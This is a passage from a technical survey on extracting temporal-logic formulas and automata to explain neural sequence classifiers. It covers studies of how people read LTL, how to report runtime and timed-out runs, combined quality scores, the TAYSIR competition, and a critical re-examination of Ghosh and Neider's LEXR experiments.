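Studies by Greenman and colleagues used formulas closer to the small ones that extraction methods aim for. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested how well students and researchers translate short LTL formulas into English and English sentences into LTL. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) extended this to finite words. The table shows the share of wrong answers. The questions differed between groups, so small differences in these shares mean little.

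| Readers | Kind of words | LTL to English | English to LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 logic students | infinite | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | infinite | 15% | 28% |
| 11 logic students | infinite | 24% | 47% |
| 22 students of temporal logic | both | 16% | 21% |
| 18 students of temporal logic | both | 16% | 25% |
| 24 researchers | both | 20% | 34% |
| 24 students new to LTL | infinite | 39% | 63% |

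Reading formulas was easier than writing them for every group. Most users of an extracted formula only have to read it. But to explain a query region with Ghosh and Neider's method, a user must also write a formula describing that region, and a mistake in that formula produces a correct answer about a region the user didn't intend.

Some of the misread formulas were very small. The formula r → X X X r, which has five distinct sub-formulas, means that if the red light is on in the first step, it is on again three steps later. Four of the 11 students and four of the researchers took this to apply at every step, as if it began with G. About half of the 57 students misunderstood "until", thinking that a word could satisfy a U b without b ever occurring, as long as a always held.

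People also make errors that are specific to finite words. For example, G(r → X(¬r ∧ X r)) requires that whenever the red light is on, it is off at the next step and on again at the step after that. No finite word with a red light can satisfy this, because the last red light would have to be followed by another. Seven people missed this, including one of the researchers. One answer described the blinking pattern and added that the word must have at least three steps.

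People did much better when they only had to decide whether a given word satisfies a formula. In the study of finite words, students of temporal logic were wrong in 2% to 3% of cases, researchers in 8%, and beginners in 20% to 27%. So trained readers can usually apply a short formula to a word, even if they are less good at saying what the formula means in general.

Training may help with such errors. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated tutor, built using this research, that adapts its exercises to each learner's mistakes.

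### How often researchers test readability

Siu and colleagues also looked for papers from 2012 to 2022 that describe temporal-logic specifications as interpretable, and found 25. Three cited social science research to support the claim, and none tested it on people other than the authors.

A much wider survey, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025), found 18,254 papers on explainable AI through a database search. Only 253 mentioned some kind of human evaluation in the title or abstract. Suh and colleagues read these and found a human study in 128, or 0.7% of the total. The true share is probably higher, because the search misses any study that the title and abstract don't describe in the expected words. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. But they also cite an earlier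 review of 300 papers from leading conferences, about one in five of which included an evaluation with users.

The existing studies vary in quality. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part. In many others, researchers only asked participants whether they found a method explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse one.

Recent work on automata can have the same gap. *CEDAR* presents automata as an interface that people can verify, but one of its authors supplied all the human feedback on the rules. As the paper acknowledges, its experiments therefore don't measure whether different people would interpret a rule differently.

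### The case for counting anyway

Reporting size is reasonable because a program can measure thousands of formulas in seconds, and two laboratories that use the same rules will get the same numbers. Researchers also don't need an experiment to know that an automaton with 30,000 states or a formula with three million nodes is unreadable.

Preferring small formulas also guards against over-fitting, which is why *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (2024) looks for a minimal formula. It also rules out some bad explanations that are not especially long. For example, the blinking-light formula that confused people means the same on finite words as G ¬r, "the red light is never on". G ¬r has only three nodes, so a learner that guarantees minimal size would never return the longer formula.

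Suh and colleagues object that a concise explanation isn't necessarily a clear one, and the misreadings of r → X X X r support this. Size is therefore more useful for rejecting explanations too large to understand than for ranking the rest, though it is a sensible way to choose between two formulas that are equally faithful and use the same operators. The experiments give no reason to believe that people understand a formula of size 5 better than one of size 7, and they did not compare formulas with automata.

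### Explaining one verdict at a time

If a formula is hard to understand as a whole, a program can explain its verdict on a single word. Fionda and colleagues do this for LTL on finite words. In their example, the delivery robot with the charging rule must also deliver after every request:

G(request → F deliver) ∧ G(low → X charge)

Suppose the record has two steps. The robot receives a request at step 1, and at step 2 it receives another request while its battery is low. It never delivers or charges, so the record violates the formula. Fionda and colleagues give two kinds of explanation:

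- A *sufficient reason* is a set of observations that guarantees the verdict, whatever else happens in a record of the same length. "Low battery at step 2" is sufficient on its own, because the record ends there. "A request but no delivery at step 2" is also sufficient.
- A *minimal change* is a set of observations that, if reversed, would reverse the verdict. One such change adds a delivery at step 2 and removes the low battery. Another adds a delivery at step 1 and removes both the request and the low battery at step 2. The second is longer, but it still counts as minimal because all three of its parts are necessary.

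Fionda and colleagues tested the method on six sets of real event logs. Where the program could list every explanation in time, the median sufficient reason contained four to six observations, depending on the logs, and the median minimal change contained 12 to 20. A single reason is therefore short enough to read, but one verdict may have many. The median number of sufficient reasons per verdict ranged from 12 to 177, and in 2,369 of 3,422 cases the program ran out of time before listing all the explanations.

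These explanations could reduce the bias towards "valid", because they direct attention to what would change the verdict. Siu and colleagues recommend showing people example runs next to the formula, and Hurley and colleagues suggest generating runs that only just satisfy it. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* describes a method in which people don't have to read the formula at all. They only label example runs and answer questions in plain language while the program learns the formula.

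When the formula explains a network, a sufficient reason holds only for the formula, and the network may classify some of the other words covered by that reason differently. A minimal change turns a word that the formula rejects into a similar word that it accepts, so running both words through the network tests whether the network's answer changes too.

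## Measuring computation time and choosing between size, fidelity and cost

Anyone who has the explanation and the network can measure size and fidelity again later, but someone has to record computation time during the extraction. A single total in seconds is little help in predicting how long the same method would take on another network or computer.

### Where the time goes

An extraction spends its time in up to four places:

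- Queries: running the network on words, both for the learner and for the tests of each proposal.
- Learning: filling an observation table, solving constraints or enumerating formulas.
- Checking: drawing test words, running the explanation on them and comparing the answers.
- Translation: converting a formula into an automaton or the reverse, if the user needs the other form.

Timing each stage separately shows where an improvement comes from. *Comparing Neural Network Encodings for Logic-based Explainability* (Carvalho, Oliveira and Rocha, 2025) does this for two ways of writing a network as logical constraints, which are then used to compute explanations that consist of input features. The newer encoding was up to 18% faster at building the constraints, but no faster at computing explanations from them. The overall gain of up to 16% would not have shown this difference.

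Evaluations should report the number of network queries alongside the running time, because the query count doesn't depend on the hardware and lets a reader estimate the running time for a larger network. Suppose one learner needs 100,000 queries and 60 seconds of its own computation, while another needs 50,000 queries and 120 seconds. On a small network that answers each query in 0.1 milliseconds, the first takes 70 seconds in total and the second takes 125. On a large network that needs 50 milliseconds per query, the first takes about 84 minutes and the second about 44.

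*Results of Neural-Checker Toolbox in Taysir 2023 Competition* (Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, 2023) reports the extraction time, number of queries and number of states for each network in TAYSIR, a competition in extracting simple models. Extraction used 129 membership queries each for an LSTM and a small transformer, but took 46 seconds for the LSTM and 16 for the transformer.

A query count also needs a definition, as the figure of 129 illustrates. Both networks have an alphabet of 64 symbols, and both automata have two states. To fill its table, L\* needs the empty word and 64 extensions of each state, or 129 words in total. The count therefore excludes the words in the equivalence test. With ε = δ = 0.01, the first test takes about 530 words, four times as many as the table. Word length matters too, because an RNN takes one step per symbol, so the total number of symbols is a better measure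 when some words are much longer than others. Storing answers for reuse also complicates the count. Muškardin and colleagues, who entered the same competition, computed the network's answers on all the known validation words in advance and used those words as extra tests.

### Runs that reach the time limit

Ghosh and Neider's experiments used a time limit of 400 seconds. If a run reaches this limit, we know only that it would have taken longer. Statisticians call this a censored observation. Suppose method A finishes seven of ten runs in 20 seconds each and reaches the limit in the other three, while method B finishes all ten in 100 seconds each.

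| Summary | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the finished runs | 20 s | 100 s |
| Mean, counting stopped runs as 400 s | 134 s | 100 s |
| Median | 20 s | 100 s |
| Share finished | 70% | 100% |
| Penalized average, factor 2 | 254 s | 100 s |
| Penalized average, factor 10 | 1,214 s | 100 s |

The first row leaves out the longest runs. The second row gives a lower bound on the true mean, which would be 1,094 seconds if the three stopped runs needed an hour each. This bound also depends on the time limit. With a limit of 200 seconds, A's mean would drop to 74 seconds and A would look faster than B.

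The median is correct here however long the three long runs would have taken, but it doesn't reflect their length. *ParamILS* (2014), which presents a method for tuning the settings of algorithms, reports that tuning for the lowest median produced settings that timed out on a large share of the problems, though always on less than half. Its developers preferred a penalized average, which counts each stopped run as a multiple of the time limit. *The QBF Gallery 2023* (2026), an evaluation of logic solvers, still uses this measure with a factor of 2, so a run stopped at 900 seconds counts as 1,800.

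The factor is arbitrary, and Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden (2022) point out another flaw in *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions*, which is that the penalized average can fall when the limit rises. If A's three long runs would each finish after 450 seconds, raising the limit from 400 to 500 seconds lowers A's average from 254 to 149 seconds, although A runs for longer. Averages from experiments with different limits therefore cannot be compared directly, and *On the evaluation of (meta-)solver approaches* (2022) recommends rescaling them to a fixed range first.

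The way unsolved tasks are counted can reverse a published ranking. Bathie and colleagues tested formula learners and averaged their times over solved tasks only. On the 1,800 "subset" tasks, Scarlet averaged 10.58 seconds and Bolt 3.69, so Bolt looks almost three times as fast. But Scarlet solved 1,304 tasks and Bolt only 1,082. If each unsolved task counts as 120 seconds, twice the time limit, Scarlet averages about 41 seconds and Bolt about 50.

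Survival analysis can include the stopped runs without assigning them a finishing time. It estimates the probability that a run is still going after a given time, and counts a run stopped at 400 seconds as taking longer than 400 seconds. *Run2Survive* (2020) uses this method to choose among algorithms, and compares it with leaving out the stopped runs, using the time limit as their running time, and penalizing them.

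Graham and colleagues show that a user's preferences, if they satisfy six conditions such as preferring a faster answer to a slower one, amount to maximizing the average of a utility that declines with time and reaches zero at the limit. A user who needs an explanation within a minute and doesn't care how much sooner it arrives would give A a score of 0.7 and B a score of 0. If the same user could wait five minutes, A would still score 0.7 and B would score 1. The simplest way to serve users with either deadline is to publish the share of runs finished within 10 seconds, a minute, five minutes and so on.

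### Unfinished explanations

Stopped runs also affect the averages for size and fidelity. Suppose A's seven finished runs each gave an automaton with 5 states and 100% fidelity, and the three stopped runs each left one with 300 states and 90% fidelity. The averages over all ten are 93.5 states and 97%, which match none of the runs. Leaving out the stopped runs gives 5 states and 100%, which hides the fact that three runs didn't finish, so finished and stopped runs need separate figures.

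The method also determines what a run can return if it is stopped early. A search that tries formulas in order of size has nothing to return until it succeeds. L\* can return its last hypothesis. In their competition entry, Mayr and colleagues instead built a new automaton from the current observation table when time ran out, which let them also use the queries made since the last hypothesis. For one network trained on protein data, this gave an automaton of about 16,000 states after 21 hours and 4.8 million membership queries. The run had not yet reached its first equivalence query, so the error could be measured only on the competition's separate test words, where the automaton disagreed with the network on 2.2%.

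### Settings that change the balance

The user can influence the result through five settings:

- A smaller ε finds rarer disagreements, which usually makes the explanation larger. Cutting ε to a tenth also takes about ten times as many test words.
- A longer time limit lets more runs finish. If the network has no compact description, it may only produce a larger automaton.
- A limit on size stops the growth directly. Muškardin and colleagues used KV, a relative of L\* that needs one round of learning per state, so limiting the rounds limits the states.
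- A narrower query region leaves less behaviour to explain, but a formula must then also describe the region's boundary.
- Giving up minimality saves time at the price of longer formulas. Bathie and colleagues found that if Bolt switched from enumerating formulas to combining them later than size 8, more tasks timed out, while an earlier switch solved about as many tasks but took longer and gave much larger formulas.

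A setting doesn't always trade one benefit for another. In the last result, switching too early made Bolt both slower and worse. A larger automaton isn't always more faithful either. For three TAYSIR networks, Muškardin and colleagues stopped KV after 200, 1,500 and 500 rounds and got automata with errors of 0.7% to 1.5%. Mayr and colleagues extracted automata with 16,000 to 34,000 states from the same networks, and these had errors of 2.2% to 5.2%.

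### The Pareto front

One explanation dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The explanations that no other dominates form the Pareto front. These five invented formulas explain the same network:

| Formula | Nodes | Fidelity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 80% | 1 s |
| B | 5 | 95% | 8 s |
| C | 9 | 94% | 3 s |
| D | 15 | 98% | 60 s |
| E | 40 | 99% | 300 s |

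For size and fidelity, the front consists of A, B, D and E. B dominates C because it is both shorter and more faithful. If time is included, C is also on the front, since it took 3 seconds and B took 8. Those five seconds hardly matter when extracting a single explanation, but they might when extracting a new one after every training step.

The front shows how many extra nodes each gain in fidelity requires. Going from B to D adds ten nodes and gains three percentage points, while going from D to E adds 25 nodes for one more point. The front doesn't determine which of the four to choose, and it is only as reliable as the measurements. If the fidelities come from 1,000 test words, C could score higher than B on a new sample and return to the front.

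### Combining the measures into one score

A program that tunes its own settings needs a single number to optimise. Sabbatini and Calegari, in *Symbolic Knowledge-Extraction Evaluation Metrics*, propose the FiRe score for rules extracted from a classifier:

FiRe = p · ⌈r/ψ⌉ · r^0.05

Here p is the error, r is the number of rules, and the brackets mean rounding up. Lower scores are better. The user chooses ψ, and a larger value makes size matter less. The last factor only breaks ties between explanations that are equal after rounding.

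Description length, an older idea, adds the bits needed to write down the explanation to the bits needed to list the words it gets wrong. For example, each node might take 4 bits. With 1,000 test words, each exception takes 10 bits, which is enough to give every word its own number.

The table applies both scores to the five formulas, with nodes in place of rules and one minus the fidelity as the error.

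| Formula | FiRe, ψ = 1 | FiRe, ψ = 10 | FiRe, ψ = 40 | Bits, 100 words | Bits, 500 words | Bits, 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.414 | 0.207 | 0.207 | 148 | 908 | 28,008 |
| B | 0.271 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 55 | 245 | 7,020 |
| C | 0.603 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 78 | 306 | 8,436 |
| D | 0.344 | 0.046 | 0.023 | 74 | 150 | 2,860 |
| E | 0.481 | 0.048 | 0.012 | 167 | 205 | 1,560 |

B, D or E can win under either score. Sabbatini and Calegari acknowledge that different values of ψ can reverse a ranking and advise users to look at the trade-offs each value implies. Rounding makes this harder, because D wins at ψ = 13, E at ψ = 14 and D again at ψ = 15. In description length, the number of test words sets the trade-off, as ψ does in the other score. That is reasonable if the words are a fixed set of data, but a user can run a network on as many words as they like, and testing enough of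 them will make the most faithful formula win.

FiRe also cannot rank exact explanations by size, because its score is zero whenever the error is zero. A perfect automaton with 30,000 states therefore ties with a perfect one with two. Extracted automata often reach zero error on a test set, as several did in TAYSIR, although Sabbatini and Calegari consider it practically impossible. Their later score, described in *ICE* (2024), also covers completeness, the share of cases for which the rules give an answer, and users can adapt it to the task. More weights let a score match a user's priorities more closely, but they also give researchers more ways to influence which method scores best. A combined score is safest when researchers fix the weights before seeing the results and also publish the separate measurements.

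### The TAYSIR competition

The TAYSIR competition used such a score in spring 2023. In *TAYSIR Competition*, Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues (2023) describe training more than 10,000 networks and selecting 21. The first track had 11 networks that accept or reject sequences from artificial languages and protein data. The second had 10 language models, and entries had to predict the probability of a whole sequence. Most of the 21 networks were RNNs, and each track included one transformer. Participants received the networks and some validation data and could submit any kind of model. More than 40 teams registered, and seven made a submission.

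The score, where lower is better, was

½ · error + ¼ · memory ratio + ¼ · time ratio.

The error measured disagreement with the network, not with the true labels. In the second track, it was the squared difference between the probabilities, scaled up because the differences were tiny. The two ratios compared the submitted model's memory use and processor time during prediction with the network's. Extraction time and the number of states did not count.

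The memory figure mostly measured the software that ran the submissions. That software used about 120 megabytes even for an empty model, whereas an automaton with 1,000 states and ten symbols takes 37 kilobytes, according to Muškardin and colleagues. On six networks of the first track, the leading teams made almost no errors, so memory decided the order. Kawa_yo won all six with models that used 89 to 93 megabytes. That is less than the organisers had measured for an empty model, so the advantage probably came from different versions of the software libraries. Eyraud and colleagues concede that this effect made the measure less useful.

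A model could also score well without explaining anything. For one of the protein networks, Mayr and colleagues found that longer extraction made their automata worse, and they submitted one that rejects every sequence. Its error was 32.7%. Kawa_yo's winning entry had the same error and used slightly less memory. Muškardin and colleagues' entry had a slightly lower error but came third.

According to the organisers' web page, TAYSIR's *Transformers+RNN* (2023), EdiMuskardin (Muškardin and colleagues) was the overall winner and NeuralChecker (Mayr and colleagues) was the runner-up. EdiMuskardin came first on only four of the 11 networks in the first track, but had or tied for the lowest error on ten. In the second track, it won on nine of the ten networks according to the published results, although Eyraud and colleagues write that it won on all ten.

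Both teams extracted DFAs for the first track. For the second, EdiMuskardin used Moore machines, automata in which each state has an output. The team sorted the probabilities the network gave to known sequences, divided them into 10 to 200 intervals, and learned a machine in which each state outputs one of the intervals. The prediction is the average of that interval. These machines had 55 to 1,412 states. NeuralChecker used automata with a probability for each next symbol, and most of these were smaller and less accurate than EdiMuskardin's machines.

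A model could score well without being readable. On the hardest artificial language in the first track, EdiMuskardin won with a 7,708-state DFA. Muškardin and colleagues print error rates of 0.075% for this DFA and 0.12% for the 200-state one, but these should be about 7.5% and 12%, because the official results give the larger DFA's error as the fraction 0.075. The extra states add almost no computation time per prediction, but they make the automaton too large for a person to read.

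## Checking a published comparison of formulas and automata

In the main published comparison of formulas and automata extracted from the same networks, Ghosh and Neider (2020) test their method, LEXR ("LTL explains RNNs"), against an automaton method. The formulas were usually smaller, but they were more faithful for only some of the networks, and part of that advantage in fidelity probably comes from a flaw in how the automaton method handled query regions. The experiments therefore support a weaker claim than the one in the abstract, which describes the formulas as "more accurate and easier-to-understand" than the automata.

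### The design

Ghosh and Neider trained six LSTMs, each with three layers of ten units. Three learned the rules F a, F(a ∧ X b) and G(a → X b) over the alphabet {a, b, c}. The others learned balanced parentheses, valid e-mail addresses and the alternating bit protocol, in which two machines take turns sending numbered messages and acknowledgements. They used 6,000 or 20,000 random words for each network, training it on 80% of them. All six networks scored above 99.9% on the rest.

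Ghosh and Neider wrote between 7 and 19 query regions in LTL for each network, 66 across all networks. LEXR searched for a formula for each region, using the SAT-based learner and the counterexample loop. The competing method was Mayr and Yovine's version of L\*, which Ghosh and Neider modified to handle query regions. Both methods used the same random tests, with ε = δ = 0.05, and a limit of 400 seconds. Ghosh and Neider repeated every experiment 250 times and reported averages without any measure of spread. They also printed one formula per query, chosen because its score was close to the average.

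The accuracy reported in the comparison is fidelity, measured on a separate test set for the network and region together. If LEXR reaches the time limit, it returns its last formula, even if an earlier one agreed with the network more often.

### The eight queries in the main table

The paper's main table covers two of the networks. The last column below adds the number of states in the smallest DFA for the exact answer, assuming the network follows its rule perfectly.

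| Network | Query region | Formula: size, fidelity, time | Automaton: states, fidelity, time | States needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F a | all words | 2, 100%, 3.09 s | 2, 100%, 0.29 s | 2 |
| F a | no words | 1, 100%, 0.86 s | 80.9, 44.7%, limit reached | 1 |
| F a | F b | 5, 100%, 13.48 s | 27.3, 98.5%, 218.21 s | 4 |
| F a | F ¬b | 2, 100%, 3.06 s | 2, 100%, 0.28 s | 2 |
| F(a ∧ X b) | all words | 5, 100%, 15.98 s | 3, 100%, 0.39 s | 3 |
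| F(a ∧ X b) | no words | 1, 100%, 0.85 s | 1, 100%, 0.28 s | 1 |
| F(a ∧ X b) | F c | 6.9, 56.9%, limit reached | 43.7, 99.0%, 381.67 s | 6 |
| F(a ∧ X b) | G a | 1, 100%, 0.84 s | 1, 100%, 0.28 s | 1 |

In five of the eight rows, both methods found an exact answer, and LEXR took 3 to 41 times as long. LEXR did clearly better in two rows, both for the network that learned F a. For the region F b, it spent 11.1 of its 13.5 seconds on learning and the rest on testing about 1,400 words, or roughly ten rounds of the loop.

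The automaton method did much better on the region F c. LEXR scored 56.9% there, which is very poor, because one of the two trivial explanations (accept everything or reject everything) is always right on at least half of the test words. The exact answer, F c ∧ F(a ∧ X b), has size 8. The printed formula has size 7, and Ghosh and Neider expect LEXR would have found the exact one with more time.

The paper concludes that the averages slightly favour LEXR. For fidelity, this depends on a single row, in which an automaton of about 81 states fails to describe "no words". Over all eight rows, LEXR's formulas average 94.6% and the automata 92.8%. Without that row, the averages are 93.8% and 99.6%.

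The main text and the appendix also give different results for the automata for F c. The main table gives a fidelity of 99.0% and an average time of 381.67 seconds, while the appendix gives 100% and lists both methods as timed out. If a stopped run counts as 400 seconds, that average means at least 12 of the 250 runs finished early. The difference doesn't affect which method did better on this query.

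### Results for all six networks

The appendix describes the remaining queries mostly through bar charts and short summaries. The table combines these with the main results.

| Network | Queries | Fidelity | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F a | 11 | formulas 100% on all; automata above 98% on seven, about 45% on three | formulas smaller on most | formulas faster on seven |
| F(a ∧ X b) | 7 | equal on six; automata better on one | both small on six; formulas smaller on one | under 16 s on six; limit reached on one |
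| G(a → X b) | 7 | formulas better on six | formulas smaller on most | formulas faster on most |
| Parentheses | 12 | formulas better on nine, automata on three | formulas at most 8; automata at least 44 | formulas faster on nine, never finished on three |
| E-mail | 19 | automata better on at least eight | formulas much smaller | formulas slightly slower in general |
| Protocol | 10 | similar on five; automata better on five | formulas smaller on eight | formulas slower on most |

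The abstract's claim of "more accurate" therefore holds for two of the three synthetic networks and most of the parentheses queries, but not for the e-mail or protocol networks. In the summary of their experiments, Ghosh and Neider say only that the two methods are comparable in average accuracy and that the formulas are much smaller, which fits their data better than the abstract does.

The parentheses queries were also easier than they look. For six of the twelve, the correct answer is "reject everything", as in the region containing the words that start with a closing parenthesis. For three others, it is "accept only words without parentheses". LEXR reached 100% fidelity on these nine queries, none of which required describing how parentheses match. On the other three, it always ran out of time and averaged 54% fidelity. Judging by the printed formulas, these three include the query for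 all words. LTL can't express balanced parentheses exactly, but a formula could still have described shallow nesting.

For the e-mail network, the automata were more faithful than the formulas mainly on queries where the network broke the intended rule. The automata had more than 100 states on average, so a user would have to choose between a short, inaccurate formula and a faithful automaton that is too large to understand.

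### Why the automata sometimes failed so badly

"Reject everything" needs only one state, yet for the F a network the automaton method ran for 400 seconds and returned about 81 states. On the F(a ∧ X b) network, the same method solved the same task in 0.28 seconds. The difference suggests that the modified method answered its two kinds of query inconsistently. The following explanation is an inference from the published results:

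1. L\* begins with membership queries for the empty word and the words a, b and c. Suppose the program passes these to the network without checking whether they belong to the query region.
2. The F a network accepts the word a, so L\* proposes an automaton that accepts a.
3. The equivalence test does take the region into account. Because the region is empty, the test reports that the automaton must reject some word it accepts.
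4. L\* then asks about related words, and the network still accepts those containing an a. If the program stores the corrected answer for each counterexample, every counterexample becomes an exception that may need its own states.

The F(a ∧ X b) network rejects all four initial words. The first automaton therefore rejects everything, which is correct for an empty region, and the method stops.

All eight rows of the main table fit this explanation. The automaton method succeeded when the exact answer was the same as the network's own language, or when "reject everything" was correct and was also the method's first proposal. It failed in the other three rows, including the "contains a and b" query, where its automata averaged 27.3 states although four are enough. The appendix shows the same pattern for G(a → X b). The formulas were more faithful than the automata on every query except the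 one for all words, which is the only one of the seven regions that leaves the network's language unchanged.

A related experiment shows that such queries needn't cause difficulty. When Mayr and colleagues searched for a network's violations of a requirement, they answered each membership query for the network and the requirement together. For a parentheses network in which they found no violations, their method returned an empty automaton in 0.012 seconds or less at its loosest setting (ε = 0.005). The networks and computers were different, but the answer to this task was also an automaton that rejects everything.

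If the inference is correct, it considerably weakens the evidence that the formulas have higher fidelity. The parentheses network presumably accepts the one-symbol word without parentheses, so the flaw would affect all nine queries on which the formulas scored higher for that network, and all six for G(a → X b). Ghosh and Neider suggest that some languages are easy to learn as LTL formulas but not as DFAs. Their evidence comes from the F a network, where the automata scored about 45% on three queries. The correct answer to two of these is "reject everything", which needs one state, and the correct answer to the third is G a, which needs two. These results are therefore weak evidence about automata in general.

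Comparing the methods on the query for all words avoids the problem, because that query isn't restricted to a region. Both methods were exact on the networks for F a and F(a ∧ X b). The formulas had no advantage on G(a → X b), and the automata were probably more faithful on parentheses.

### Which words the tests used

The paper does not give the distribution of the random words in its experiments or the size of the test set used to measure fidelity. Every fidelity value in the tables depends on that distribution.

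One counterexample that Ghosh and Neider published has 34 symbols, so the verifier's test words could be long, but they can't all have been long and uniformly random. For the F a network and the region G a, LEXR returned G a, "only a's". If the verifier had tested uniformly random ten-symbol words, "reject everything" would almost always have passed before LEXR reached G a. The verifier must have drawn many very short words or chosen some from inside the region. Ghosh and Neider say it can sample both inside and outside the region.

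The failed automaton for "no words" had a fidelity of 44.7%, which means that it accepted 55.3% of the test words. If it still behaved roughly like the F a network, only about 55% of the test words contained an a, compared with 98% of uniformly random ten-symbol words. The test set may therefore have contained similar numbers of accepted and rejected words. That would be a sensible choice, but the scores would then be a poor guide to how often an explanation is right on uniformly random words or on a network's real inputs.

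### Reading the printed formulas

Several of the printed formulas are hard to read despite being short. Here, l and r stand for the left and right parentheses.

| Network and region | Printed formula | Plain meaning |
|---|---|---|
| G(a → X b), all words | G((X(c U b)) U (b ∨ c)) | after every a come zero or more c's and then a b |
| Parentheses, all words | ((F l) U ¬(F l)) ∧ ¬((¬(F l)) U r) | the word doesn't end with a left parenthesis or begin with a right one, and any word with a right parenthesis also has a left one |
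| Protocol, all words | G((ack0 ∨ G(msg0 ∨ msg1)) → X msg1) | msg1 immediately follows every ack0, and the last symbol is ack1 |
| E-mail, first symbol a digit | X X X X X "." | the sixth symbol is a dot |

The first formula is equivalent to G(a → X(c U b)), which also has size 7 but is much easier to read. A learner that optimizes only size may return either of them. This formula did show that the network accepts c's between an a and the following b.

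Even so, the formula may not describe the network's mistakes correctly. For the region F a, LEXR returned another formula for the same network, which amounts to "the word contains an a, and every run of a's is followed immediately by a b". The first formula accepts acb and rejects aab, and the second does the opposite. The second also rejects the 34-symbol word that revealed the network's error, although this word contains an a and the network accepts it. Both formulas can meet a 5% error target because they may be wrong on different rare words.

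Ghosh and Neider interpret the e-mail formula as a dot in the fifth position, but five X ("next") operators, counted from the first symbol, refer to the sixth.

This formula also doesn't constrain the first symbol. It should accept only words inside the region, but it accepts `ppppp.` (where `p` stands for a letter), which is outside the region because it starts with a letter. About 19% of uniformly random words of at least six symbols have a dot in sixth place and don't start with a digit, and the formula would be wrong on all of them. It probably comes from a run that reached the time limit. The formula is therefore weak evidence about which invalid addresses the network accepts, although the counterexamples behind it show that the network does accept some.

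The empty word may explain another odd result. For protocol words without ack1, LEXR returned ¬(msg0 ∨ (msg1 ∨ (ack0 ∨ ack1))), which Ghosh and Neider treat as equivalent to "false". Both formulas are false for every non-empty word, so only the empty word can distinguish them. But the returned formula has size 8 and "false" has size 1, and a learner that guarantees minimal size would have returned "false" if it had fitted the examples. In this region, the network therefore probably accepts only the empty word.

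### Faults behind high test scores

The study's most useful result is that LEXR found faults in networks that looked almost perfect. The e-mail network made about one mistake on about 3,800 random words, an accuracy of 99.97%. Queries about particular kinds of invalid address then showed that it accepted some addresses that start with a digit, some with two @ signs and some with no dot after the @.

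The query region is an advantage when looking for faults. Someone who suspects a particular fault can describe the suspicious words in LTL and ask which of them the network accepts. If it should accept none, a single accepted word proves a fault, and anyone can confirm it by running the network on that word again. This evidence doesn't depend on the fidelity of the formula or on the distribution of the test words.

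Queries that find no fault are weaker evidence, because ε limits errors as a share of all words, not of the words in the region. LEXR also returned "false" for addresses that start with @ or a dot and for addresses made only of digits. Ghosh and Neider describe these queries as sanity checks that the network passed.

Mayr and colleagues' search for violations shows that an automaton method could use query regions in the same way, so finding these faults doesn't by itself mean that formulas are better than automata.

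### Later work and what faster learners would change

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the comparison. Ghosh and Neider have released their code, the trained networks and a file of results, so other researchers could check how the program answered membership queries and which words it drew. A new comparison should also include Weiss and colleagues' method, which Ghosh and Neider cite but didn't test. That method was fast and accurate on networks that correspond to small automata.

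Later research has concentrated on learning formulas from examples, and its faster learners could replace LEXR's SAT-based one. Neider and Roy's survey covers two methods that train a graph neural network on labelled words and then convert its weights into an LTL formula. In Luo and colleagues' method, the formula may not match the trained network. Wan and colleagues later restricted the weights so that a program can reliably extract a matching formula. Both methods train a new network, so they don't directly explain an existing RNN.

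Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, learn both DFAs and LTL formulas to explain black-box systems. Their method needs only examples of what a system does, so it suits someone who has recordings of the system but can't query it. The formula "true" fits any set of positive examples, so they look for a formula within a size limit that is as specific as possible, meaning that no other formula within the limit fits the examples and implies it. Lutz and Neider (2024), in *Interpretable Machine Learning via Linear Temporal Logic*, also use LTL to make machine learning easier to understand.

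If someone repeated the LEXR experiments with a current formula learner, the result for F c would be the most likely to change. The exact formula has size 8, within the range that Bolt enumerates completely, and belongs to the fragment that Scarlet searches. If the network follows its rule, fidelity should rise from 56.9% to nearly 100%. The queries that LEXR already answered exactly would only become faster.

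The effect on the e-mail and protocol networks, and on the three difficult parentheses queries, is harder to predict. Runs that reached the limit could go through more rounds of the loop, which would probably raise fidelity. But a network that makes irregular mistakes may need a long formula, and a learner that doesn't guarantee minimal size could make it even longer. The formulas might then lose some of their size advantage.

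Correcting the automaton method would probably change the comparison more than replacing the formula learner. If its membership queries took the region into account, it should need one state instead of 80.9 for "no words" and four instead of 27.3 for "contains a and b". The formulas would then lose their fidelity advantage on both queries and much of their size advantage.

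## What a report of a comparison should state

Ghosh and Neider don't state which words they drew for their tests or how the automaton method answered queries about words outside a region. Readers have to infer both from the results, though a few sentences would have explained them. A checklist for comparing formulas with automata can borrow much from existing criteria for judging explanations and running benchmarks.

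### Criteria for explanations

In 1995 Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle proposed criteria for methods that extract rules from neural networks. *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) lists five: the language of the rules, how much of the network's internal structure the method uses, the quality of the rules, the method's computational complexity, and whether it works on different kinds of network. Zhou's *Rule Extraction* (2004) divides rule quality into four parts: fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Consistency means that rules from different training sessions classify the test examples alike, and comprehensibility depends on the number of rules and of conditions per rule.

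Zhou argues that fidelity and accuracy conflict wherever the network makes a mistake, because an explanation can't both copy the mistake and correct it. When the aim is to understand a network, Zhou would therefore compare explanations by fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility, and leave out accuracy. Zhou would leave out fidelity when the network is only a means of finding accurate rules.

The 1995 criteria suit formulas and automata fairly well, but counting conditions doesn't account for nested temporal operators. The criteria also let the researcher choose the test examples, although fidelity depends on that choice.

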